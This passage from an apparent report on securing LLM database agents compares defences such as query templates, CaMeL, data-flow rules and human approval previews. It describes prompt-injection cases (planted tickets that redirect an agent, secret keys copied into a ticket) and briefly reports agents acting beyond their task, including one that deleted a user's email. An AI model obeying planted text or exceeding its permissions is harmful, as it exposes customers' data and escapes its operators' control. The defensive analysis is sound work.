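The other cases support this advice. In pgAdmin, Langroid, Neuron and the second AWS flaw, the attacker could run commands or write files on the server only if the agent's login had special rights that few reporting tasks need. With a narrower login, the same mistakes in the checker would have done far less harm.

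For an agent that only answers questions, a well-restricted login provides most of the protection. A checker is more useful when the agent must be able to make changes, because it can allow one change and block another even when the same right permits both. It also gives some protection to a company that has granted excessive rights by mistake, as many do if they follow the set-up instructions that Ma and colleagues examined.

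### A valid query for the wrong question

None of these checks can establish whether a permitted SELECT statement is the one the user meant. When the manager asks for the top customer, a query that ranks customers by value and one that ranks them by number of orders both pass the parser, the allowlist and the rewriter. The checks use only the query, which doesn't show which ranking the manager meant.

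*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving generated SQL, calls such a mistake a semantic error and notes that detecting one requires a known correct answer or a person. In its example, a query returns one result when the user wanted all those tied for first place. The support desk's query for the top customer has the same weakness. It ends with LIMIT 1, so if two customers had tied for the highest spending, the manager would see only one of them.

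Such errors are common on large databases. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, tested models on 550 questions about six invented business databases. These were the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting only queries that ran without an error:

| Databases | Tables in each | Queries that returned the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 | 87.4% |
| Moderately complex | 48 to 52 | 74.9% |
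| Complex | 168 to 177 | 68.7% |

On the complex databases, nearly a third of the queries that ran did not return the expected result. There are more ways to get a query wrong in a large database. In some of the test databases, several tables had a "status" column, each with different values, so a query could use the wrong column and still be valid. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a syntax check would be no better at finding the ones that remain.

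Two queries that mean different things can return the same rows by chance, so a match with the expected result doesn't prove that a query is right. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found 688 pairs of different questions in the Spider benchmark whose reference queries gave identical results on the standard databases. Only about three pairs still matched when the researchers ran the queries on a larger set of databases designed to expose such differences.

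Even that stricter test was often wrong. Two SQL experts judged answers from two models without knowing how the test had scored them. They considered 17.7% of the accepted answers wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other, but only about 36% of the rejected answers wrong. Checking a query is harder for a working agent, because it has no reference query to compare with.

An agent could instead refuse to answer when it seems unsure. In the system Liu and colleagues studied, the model writes 50 queries for each question, and the software groups those that return the same result. The system answers only if the largest group is big enough. The researchers chose a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions, not counting refusals as errors. By the experts' judgement, the actual rates were 20.0% and 17.2%.

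The problem arose partly because the researchers had set the threshold using the standard databases, on which some wrong queries pass as correct. Agreement among one model's queries has the same weakness as agreement between models, since all 50 queries could rank customers by amount spent when the manager meant number of orders.

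## Keeping untrusted text away from the part that writes queries

A query check runs only after the model has written a query, which planted text may already have influenced. Other designs keep that text away from whatever writes the queries. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern limits the tasks an agent can attempt.

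The main options, from strictest to most flexible, are:

| Design | What decides the queries | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A developer, in advance | The answer, if a model reads the results |
| Plan before reading | The model, before it sees any data | Values passed to later steps |
| Two models | A planning model that never sees the data | Values, and anything the reading model writes |
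| Data-flow control | The model, at any time | Whatever no rule covers |

### Fixed query templates

In the strictest design, a developer writes every query and the model only picks one and fills in the values. A template for the support desk could be:

```
SELECT id, opened_on, message
FROM tickets
WHERE region = $1 AND status = $2
ORDER BY opened_on;
```

Prepared statements work here because the command exists before the model is involved. The application should take the region from the worker's sign-in, so the model chooses only the status.

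Several tools for connecting agents to databases support such templates. *Custom Parameterized MCP Queries*, a practitioner's note, ranks them as the most useful feature of one of these tools, MCP Toolbox for Databases. DBHub's *custom tools* documentation includes a template that totals orders by category and accepts only "completed", "pending" or "cancelled" as the status. By contrast, the `execute_sql` tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* runs any valid statement, including ones that delete tables or change permissions.

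Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this pattern immune to instructions in the data, as long as no query results go back to the model. The application then has to show the rows to the user directly. If a model reads the rows to write a summary, a planted ticket can falsify the summary or get the model to pick another template. That does little harm if every template only reads data the user may see, but an attacker could exploit a template that changes email addresses.

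A related pattern limits the influence of the user's own text. After the model turns a request into a query, the application removes the request from the prompt before a model writes the answer. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model that writes the quote receives only the current offers. The customer's text can still influence the query, because the model needs that text to write it.

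A database agent restricted to templates can't answer questions that no developer foresaw, such as a manager asking whether complaints about late delivery come mostly from first-time customers. Summers and colleagues object to templates for this reason, though nobody has measured how much less useful they make an agent.

### Planning before reading

A model can write its own queries and still be safe from text planted in the data if it finishes writing before any data arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to a SQL agent that also writes Python code to analyse and chart results. Normally, such an agent reads the results of a query and sends more queries if they don't answer the question. In the safer version, code processes the rows and no language model reads them. If a user asks for the distribution of salaries in one department, the model can write the query and the charting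 code from the schema alone.

Text stored in the database then can't influence any model. The user's own text still shapes both the query and the code, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox with only the connections it needs.

They describe the drawbacks but give no figures. The agent can run a single query and chart the result as well as before, but it can no longer judge whether the data is sufficient. It also can't check whether the database stores "NYC" or "New York City" before it writes a condition. Even error messages are a problem, because they can quote stored text, and many agents rely on them to correct their queries.

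A looser version lets a model read results but not change the list of actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but not who receives it.

Another variant, called map-reduce, suits questions about many separate texts. To count this week's complaints about late delivery, the application could send each ticket to a separate model call that may answer only yes or no, then add up the answers with ordinary code. An attacker could plant instructions in a ticket to get it miscounted, but could do the same by writing a false complaint.

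### One model reads, another writes queries

A manager who wants a summary needs more than a yes-or-no answer. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them and gives the privileged model only the name of a variable, not its contents. This separates the parts of the lethal trifecta, because the model that reads untrusted content cannot itself fetch private data or send anything out.

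CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, develops this idea further. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". The privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it.

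Suppose an outsider has planted a ticket that tells AI systems to change a customer's email address, and a manager asks for a summary of the week's tickets. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
rows = run_query("SELECT message FROM tickets
                  WHERE opened_on >= CURRENT_DATE - 7")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these complaints", rows)
show_manager(summary)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the manager's request, the schema and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen any tickets.
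2. The interpreter runs the query and stores the rows, including the planted ticket, in the variable `rows`.
3. The quarantined model reads the rows. Even if the planted text takes it over completely, it has no tool for changing the database. It can only write text, which might include an UPDATE statement.
4. The interpreter stores that text in `summary` and shows it to the manager. It doesn't run the text as a command.

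The attack stops at step 3, because the only model that has read the instruction can't send a query. The manager may still receive a false or strange summary.

The design also allows some work that a stricter rule would forbid, such as reading a ticket and then looking up the order it mentions. The quarantined model extracts the order number, and the program passes it to a prepared query. A planted ticket could supply another customer's order number, but it couldn't change the query into a different command.

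This would still be harmful if the program then sent the order details to the ticket's author. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on extending the system, explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A policy checks each tool call, its arguments and their labels before allowing or denying the call. On the support desk, a policy could block the reply because the ticket's author isn't allowed to read that order.

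### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Planted text can still affect which branch of that program runs. For example, if the program escalates every ticket that the quarantined model marks as urgent, an attacker can get a planted ticket escalated.

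The guarantee holds only if everything the privileged model reads is trustworthy. That includes the schema, so a company should leave out column comments that someone untrusted could have written.

CaMeL also depends on its interpreter tracking labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite Garby and others, who showed that the interpreter can miss some indirect influences. A value may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined which branch set it. Garby and others also found that information can leak through CaMeL's retries after a policy blocks a program.

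Connecting several agents can create another gap. If one agent passes text from a database to a second agent as part of its instructions, the second agent's privileged model reads that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with a separate channel for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. They tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each model. The table gives the attack success rates:

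| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With the separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to the two models that were easy to manipulate. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

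They also ran a small test with a SQL agent, in which public data contained text meant to make the agent open a private database. With CaMeL, all five attacks failed and the agent still answered every ordinary question correctly. Five failures are statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 45%, so the argument for CaMeL here rests more on its design than on this test.

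### What the separation costs

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

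Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes only a result could show that another step was needed. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. A database agent with the same weakness could report last month's refunds as this month's, even with no attacker involved.

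CaMeL did much worse on *AgentDyn*, a benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. It completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent couldn't finish any tasks.

*AgentDyn* reveals a weakness that earlier tests mostly missed. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for such defences, require the agent to change its plan along the way. Every *AgentDyn* task requires this and also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt to log in before paying. CaMeL's score of zero is therefore a worst case. On the support desk, an agent can count open tickets without changing its plan, but it usually has to change the plan to find out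 why refunds have risen, because each query depends on the previous result.

DRIFT, another defence in the comparison, also plans first but uses a model to decide whether to allow departures from the plan, so its protection again depends partly on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o under attack, DRIFT cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% without a defence to 0.8%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 55.5% to 27.1%.

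*SPA* (2026) applies a plan-first design to agents that persist across a user's successive requests, and tests it on a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row.

### Rules on where data may flow

Summers and colleagues answer their own objection to templates by moving the safeguard into the database. The agent may write any query it likes, and the database checks which stored rows contributed to each row of the result. Their December 2025 proposal expresses the rule against prompt injection as

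∀*o* ∈ *Q*(*D*), ∀*v* ∈ *D*: (*v* ⇝ *o*) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(*v*).

Here *Q*(*D*) is the result of running query *Q* on database *D*, and *v* ⇝ *o* means that stored value *v* contributed to output row *o*. In words, no unchecked value may contribute to anything the agent reads.

To apply the rule, every table gets a column called `sanitized`. Anything that a user or an agent writes starts as false, and becomes true only after a check by a person or a program. The database then removes any output row that draws on an unchecked row. Suppose the support desk has three tickets, and the newest contains planted text:

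| Ticket | Sanitized | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | Parcel arrived late |
| 2 | true | Wrong size |
| 3 | false | Instructions to an AI system |

A query for all the messages returns tickets 1 and 2, and ticket 3 never reaches the model. But a query that counts the tickets returns nothing. Ticket 3 contributes to the count, so the database removes the result's only row, even though a number can't contain instructions. The company could avoid this by keeping the messages in a separate table and applying the rule only to that table.

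The guarantee is only as reliable as the check that sets `sanitized` to true. New tickets come from strangers, so the agent can't summarise them until a person or program has approved them. If a person reads each one, the agent saves less work. If a pattern-matching program or a guard model checks them instead, an attacker can get past it by finding text it misses.

Other rules don't need to judge what a text means. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets a doctor read customer profiles and health records but not combine them without the patient's consent. Ordinary permissions decide who may read each table, while this rule also restricts how the tables may be used together. Rules can also cover changes to data. In an accounting example, the database rejects any expense that doesn't come from a real receipt, so an agent can't invent expenses.

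With this approach, developers no longer have to predict every useful question, but someone has to list the forbidden flows. That is probably easier, since many follow from laws and existing company policy. However, a missing rule lets a harmful query through, rather than leaving a question unanswered as a missing template would.

The tests in both papers mainly measured speed. They included no attacks and did not measure how many useful answers the rules would block. Speed matters because the database has to check every query. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) notes that fully recording which rows contributed to each result can slow a query more than 10,000-fold. Summers and Wu instead rewrite the query so that the database checks the rule while computing the result. On five database engines, this added almost no time on average.

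In one test, 30% of 1,000 updates to a table broke a rule about the order in which a record's status may change. The researchers' software and GPT-5.2 both judged every update correctly, but the software was about 100 times faster. For a simple rule like this, its advantages over a model were speed and predictability rather than accuracy.

The method covers only one query at a time, and not every kind of SQL query. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant read secret keys with one query and wrote them into a customer's ticket with another. A rule against copying keys into tickets would catch a single query that did both, but it would miss a separate write, because the keys would reach the database as ordinary text from the agent. A rule that every new message must come from an approved table would block that write, but it would also block any reply the agent composed itself.

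### Following data through a whole task

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data-flow control to agents that take many steps. Its system records the user's request and each tool's inputs and outputs as database tables. Before a tool runs, the system treats the call as a proposed new row and checks where the row's values came from.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent opens an email to get a verification code, and the email also contains an instruction to buy diet pills. Buying the pills would look like any other purchase, but the system blocks it because the product number came from the email rather than the user's order history. The system also sends the agent a message identifying the broken rule and where a permitted value could come from.

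With this feedback, the system completed 61% of tasks on *AgentDyn* using the open model Qwen3 235B, and no attack succeeded. Completion was 6.5 percentage points higher than with no defence, presumably because the feedback returned agents to their tasks after an attack had diverted them. Completion was 36.2 points lower than with no defence when the system ended the task at the first violation, and 10.5 points lower when it gave a generic error message instead of the specific one.

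These results are much better than CaMeL's on the same benchmark, but the test conditions were favourable. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote separate rules for each task, using examples the researchers had corrected by hand. A support desk would need to produce suitable rules for each new request automatically. On another benchmark, overly strict rules led one model to complete fewer tasks. The attacks also used a single, well-known style of wording.

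Fixed rules were only part of the reason for the zero attack rate. In some tasks, the same document held both the information the agent needed and the planted instruction, so no rule about sources could separate them. The researchers had a language model check such documents for instructions. The support desk has the same problem whenever a ticket contains both a genuine complaint and a planted command.

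### False answers and unclear requests

A summary has to draw on the tickets, so a planted ticket can still make it false. CaMeL would show the manager the false summary, because the program runs as planned and the manager is allowed to read its output. A company can reduce the risk by having code calculate the figures and showing the original tickets beside the summary, but the manager still has to read those tickets.

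These designs also don't determine what the manager meant. If the manager asks the agent to close the old tickets, the privileged model has to choose one meaning of "old" when it writes the program. A template for closing tickets has a meaning built in, and a data-flow rule that lets managers close tickets permits any meaning. Planning first can make a wrong choice harder to catch, because an agent that looked at the tickets before closing them might notice that a customer had written yesterday and ask the manager about it.

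## Asking a person to approve the query

A manager knows which accounts they mean by "inactive", but permission rules and query checks can't determine this. The company could therefore have the agent show the manager what a query would do and wait for approval before running it. This works only if the preview makes the mistake visible and the manager reads the preview carefully enough to notice.

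### What a preview can show

Suppose the agent has turned "clear out the inactive accounts" into a query that marks customers as closed. The software around the agent can show the manager five things before running it:

| Preview | In this case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The SQL | The full UPDATE statement | The manager may not read SQL |
| A plain-language restatement | "Close every customer with no order in the past year" | It may not match the query |
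| Tables touched | Changes customers, reads orders | Doesn't show which rows |
| Number of rows affected | 310 | Doesn't show which 310 |
| A sample result | Ten of the accounts, with their last order dates | Leaves out the other 300 |

The row count is cheap and needs no technical knowledge. Suppose 40 customers have never placed an order, and another 270 have ordered before but not in the past year. "Inactive" then covers 40 accounts under one reading and 310 under the other. The software can get the number by turning the query's condition into a count:

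```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders o
  WHERE o.customer_id = c.id
    AND o.ordered_on >= CURRENT_DATE - 365);
```

This returns 310, and without the date condition it returns 40. A manager expecting a few dozen abandoned sign-ups will see at once that 310 is wrong.

The count helps less if the manager doesn't know what number to expect, or if two readings of the request select different accounts but a similar number of them. It doesn't help with "Who is our top customer?", because both queries return one row. The count can also be too low if the database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, because PostgreSQL reports only the number of customers. The preview should therefore count each table separately.

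An agent that has found both readings of an ambiguous request can show them side by side. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) presents a visual interface for telling candidate queries apart. Test users with varying SQL skills completed 84.4% of their tasks with it.

### Whether people notice a wrong query

People who know SQL can still miss mistakes in a query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared two groups of ten people who could all read and write SQL. One group checked and edited queries from a tool built on GPT-4o, and the other wrote queries by hand. The group using the tool finished each query 31% faster but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand. With so few people, the gap could be chance (p = 0.08). Most wrong answers came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible table, and participants' positive remarks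 while working didn't reliably predict a correct answer.

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024), 26 people tried to repair incorrect queries and succeeded about 56% of the time. Step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot made no significant difference, although participants found the explanations useful for locating errors. These results may be too pessimistic for a manager reading a preview, who only has to approve or reject the query.

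The most encouraging results for people without SQL come from *SQLucid* (2024). This tool describes a query in steps, shows the rows left after each step, and lets the user edit a step in plain language. In one example, the user asked about the first quarter of the year and noticed that a step kept only records from January. Thirty people tried it and two rival tools, and half of them had never used SQL:

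| Tool | Completed tasks that ended in a correct query | Completed tasks that ended in a wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 85% | 15% |
| DIY | 67% | 33% |
| MISP | 56% | 44% |

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL solved 5.4 of eight tasks on average, close to the experts' 5.9. The tool's first query was right in only 48% of tasks, so users caught many errors. They still accepted a wrong query in about one in seven completed tasks, even though they had a written task to compare it with. A manager often has only a rough idea of what "inactive" should mean, and so has less to check a query against.

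Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident even though their generic checks missed silent defects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their accuracy. To find out whether its previews work, a company should therefore plant some wrong queries and count how many its staff catch.

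Experienced reviewers can miss errors too. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports that a human reviewer passed nine wrong outputs from two data analysis agents. Five contained valid SQL with the wrong filter. A model given the full query and a list of correct filter patterns caught them.

### Who writes the restatement

The simplest way to get a restatement is to ask the model that wrote the query. It might answer, "This will close the inactive accounts." That is true under both readings, so the manager can't tell which one the query follows. A model that has misunderstood the request may also describe what it meant to do instead of what its query does.

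Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark. In one version of the test, the model summarised its intended operations before writing the SQL. The database ran 83 of the queries, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. In the other cases, a manager who approved the summary might have approved operations that the database would not perform.

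If text planted in a ticket can get the model to change a customer's email address, it can also get the model to describe the change as routine maintenance. The person approving the query then sees the attacker's description in the preview.

Software can avoid both problems by deriving the restatement from the query with fixed rules. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, introduced a system called STEPS that does this, and SQLucid uses the same method. The software splits the query into clauses and translates each one according to SQL's grammar. For the query that ranks customers by spending, the result could be:

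1. Take the orders table.
2. Group the orders by customer.
3. Rank the groups by total amount, highest first, and keep the first one.
4. Return that customer.

If the query counted orders instead, step 3 would mention the number of orders. The rules never use the manager's request or the tickets, so neither a misreading nor a planted instruction can change how they describe a given query. The idea is older than language models. *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (2009) argued for translating queries, including insertions, updates and deletions, back into ordinary language.

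Such a restatement is faithful but can be hard to follow. A manager who doesn't know the codes won't understand a condition such as "status is 4", and a long query produces a long list. Like a query checker, the translator must parse the query exactly as the database does, or it may describe a different query from the one that runs.

*Talk Less, Verify More* (2026) has a model write the question that a query seems to answer, given only the schema and the SQL. The model then compares this question with the original request. Because it doesn't see the request while writing the question, it can't simply repeat the user's wording. But the comparison may still fail, since a model could easily judge "Which customer has spent the most?" to match "Who is our top customer?" The manager should see the model's question as well as the result of the comparison.

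### How often people approve without looking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they think harder about a single decision on a whole task than about each command in it.

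Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager with live customer records, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain by the setting alone.

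Some users see no prompts at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. Surveys of developers give a similar picture:

- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.
- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%, so care with code didn't carry over to actions.

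People outside software do no better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had an assistant take some actions beyond its assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the extra ones, and 35% of these participants agreed to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some may have welcomed the extra help, as most did when the assistant offered to call the airport about a flight.

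None of these figures comes from a database agent, but the approval prompts are similar. A manager who knows less about databases than a developer knows about shell commands is unlikely to examine the prompts more closely than the developer does.

Better prompts do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Eighty people made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests:

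| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is large. However, each decision took about twice as long, and people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Every other request they saw was unsafe. In real use such requests are rare, and people probably pay less attention.

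In the Supabase demonstration, an ordinary approval prompt for the last step would have shown only a new message in a support ticket. The kind of prompt Hossain and colleagues propose would also show that the message contained rows from the table of secret keys. This information comes from a recorder outside the model, never from the agent's own description of what it did. The approval covers only the exact action reviewed, so the agent needs a new one if it changes the query afterwards.

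*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. Stored procedures, which are saved programs that a query can run by name, create the same problem in databases. If the prompt shows only the name, the manager can't see what the procedure will delete.

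### Asking only when it matters

If people catch fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, a company can improve their judgement by asking less often. On the support desk, the software could sort queries by the harm they can do:

| Query | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reads up to 200 rows that the user may see | Runs at once |
| Closes up to 20 tickets and saves their old status | Runs at once, with an undo button |
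| Closes more than 20 tickets or any accounts | Waits for approval |
| Changes an order or deletes any row | Waits for approval |
| Exports more than 200 customers' details | Waits for approval |
| Copies secret keys into a customer's ticket | Never runs |

This matches what people already do. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

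The limits have to apply to totals as well as single queries. Otherwise, an agent could export 10,000 customer records in 50 reads of 200 rows without anyone being asked for approval.

The company should set these rules itself. In Yan's study, 35 people wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer extra actions than people who had to decide on everything.

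Software outside the model also has to block the query until a person approves it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a user's email. The agent had apparently lost the instruction to wait for approval when its working memory filled up.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to decide which actions are risky. It blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, the testers had refused only six, so also requiring human approval would have stopped very few more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

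### Making a wrong approval reversible

Since people will approve some wrong queries, the company also needs a way to undo them. It can stage a change in several ways before making it permanent.

In a trial run, the software starts a transaction, runs the update, records which rows changed, and rolls everything back. The manager then sees the actual effect instead of an estimate. The record of changed rows is like a diff, the list of changes that programmers review. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to databases and production settings without scrutiny.

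The software could instead hold the transaction open until the manager decides, then commit it or roll it back. In PostgreSQL, other staff can still read the old values, but anyone who tries to change one of those 310 accounts has to wait for the manager's decision. A trial run with a saved list of account numbers avoids this wait. After approval, the software changes only the accounts on the list, and first checks that none has placed an order since the trial run. The agent must not be able to send the commit command.

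For larger changes, the agent can work on a copy of the database. Supabase recommends staging or branched databases, where a developer can try a change before merging it into the live database. A copy also shows side effects that a row count misses, such as a report that stops working. But the copy goes out of date, so a query that affected 310 accounts on last night's copy may affect 315 on the live database today.

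Restoring a backup is the last resort, and it also discards every legitimate change made since the backup, unless staff can recover single tables or rows. The company should practise restoring its backups. It should also store them where no credential the agent could obtain would let it delete them. PocketOS learned this when it lost its backups along with its live data.

Even a perfect restoration reverses only changes to the database. If closing an account automatically sends the customer a farewell email, reopening the account doesn't recall the email.

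Disclosure can't be undone. If a customer has copied secret keys from a ticket into their notes, deleting the message doesn't remove the copy. The company can replace the keys, but if an export leaks 10,000 people's home addresses, it can't change them. A person therefore has to approve an export before any data leaves, and a read-only query can deserve more caution than a reversible write. The preview can also leak data, so even a sample of ten rows should contain only what the person approving it is allowed to see.

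### Logs that lead back to the request

An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake. Supabase advises developers to log every query, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

An ordinary database log holds the login, the time and the SQL, so an update caused by a planted ticket looks like the manager's own. To explain it, the company needs to store several things together:

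- the manager's request in its original words
- every query the agent ran for it, in order
- the rows, comments and files the model had read before each query
- the preview, who approved it and when
- the old and new values of each changed row

An investigator can then see that the manager asked for a summary, the model read a certain ticket, and the update came next. This order narrows the search for the cause to a few texts, though it doesn't prove that the ticket caused the update. The company can also search for other sessions in which the agent read the same ticket.

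Dutta and Moharir propose a similar record for honest mistakes, called an execution contract. It links the request to the tables, filters, assumptions, query and answer. For the request about the top customer, it would include the assumption that "top" means total spending. The contract can expose errors even when the answer is correct. In their tests, between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came with a computation that failed their checks, though each figure is based on fewer than 25 answers.

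The company also has to protect these logs. They hold customers' details in one place, so it has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. The agent shouldn't be able to edit them. The logs also contain the planted text, which could manipulate another AI agent that the company uses to investigate the incident.
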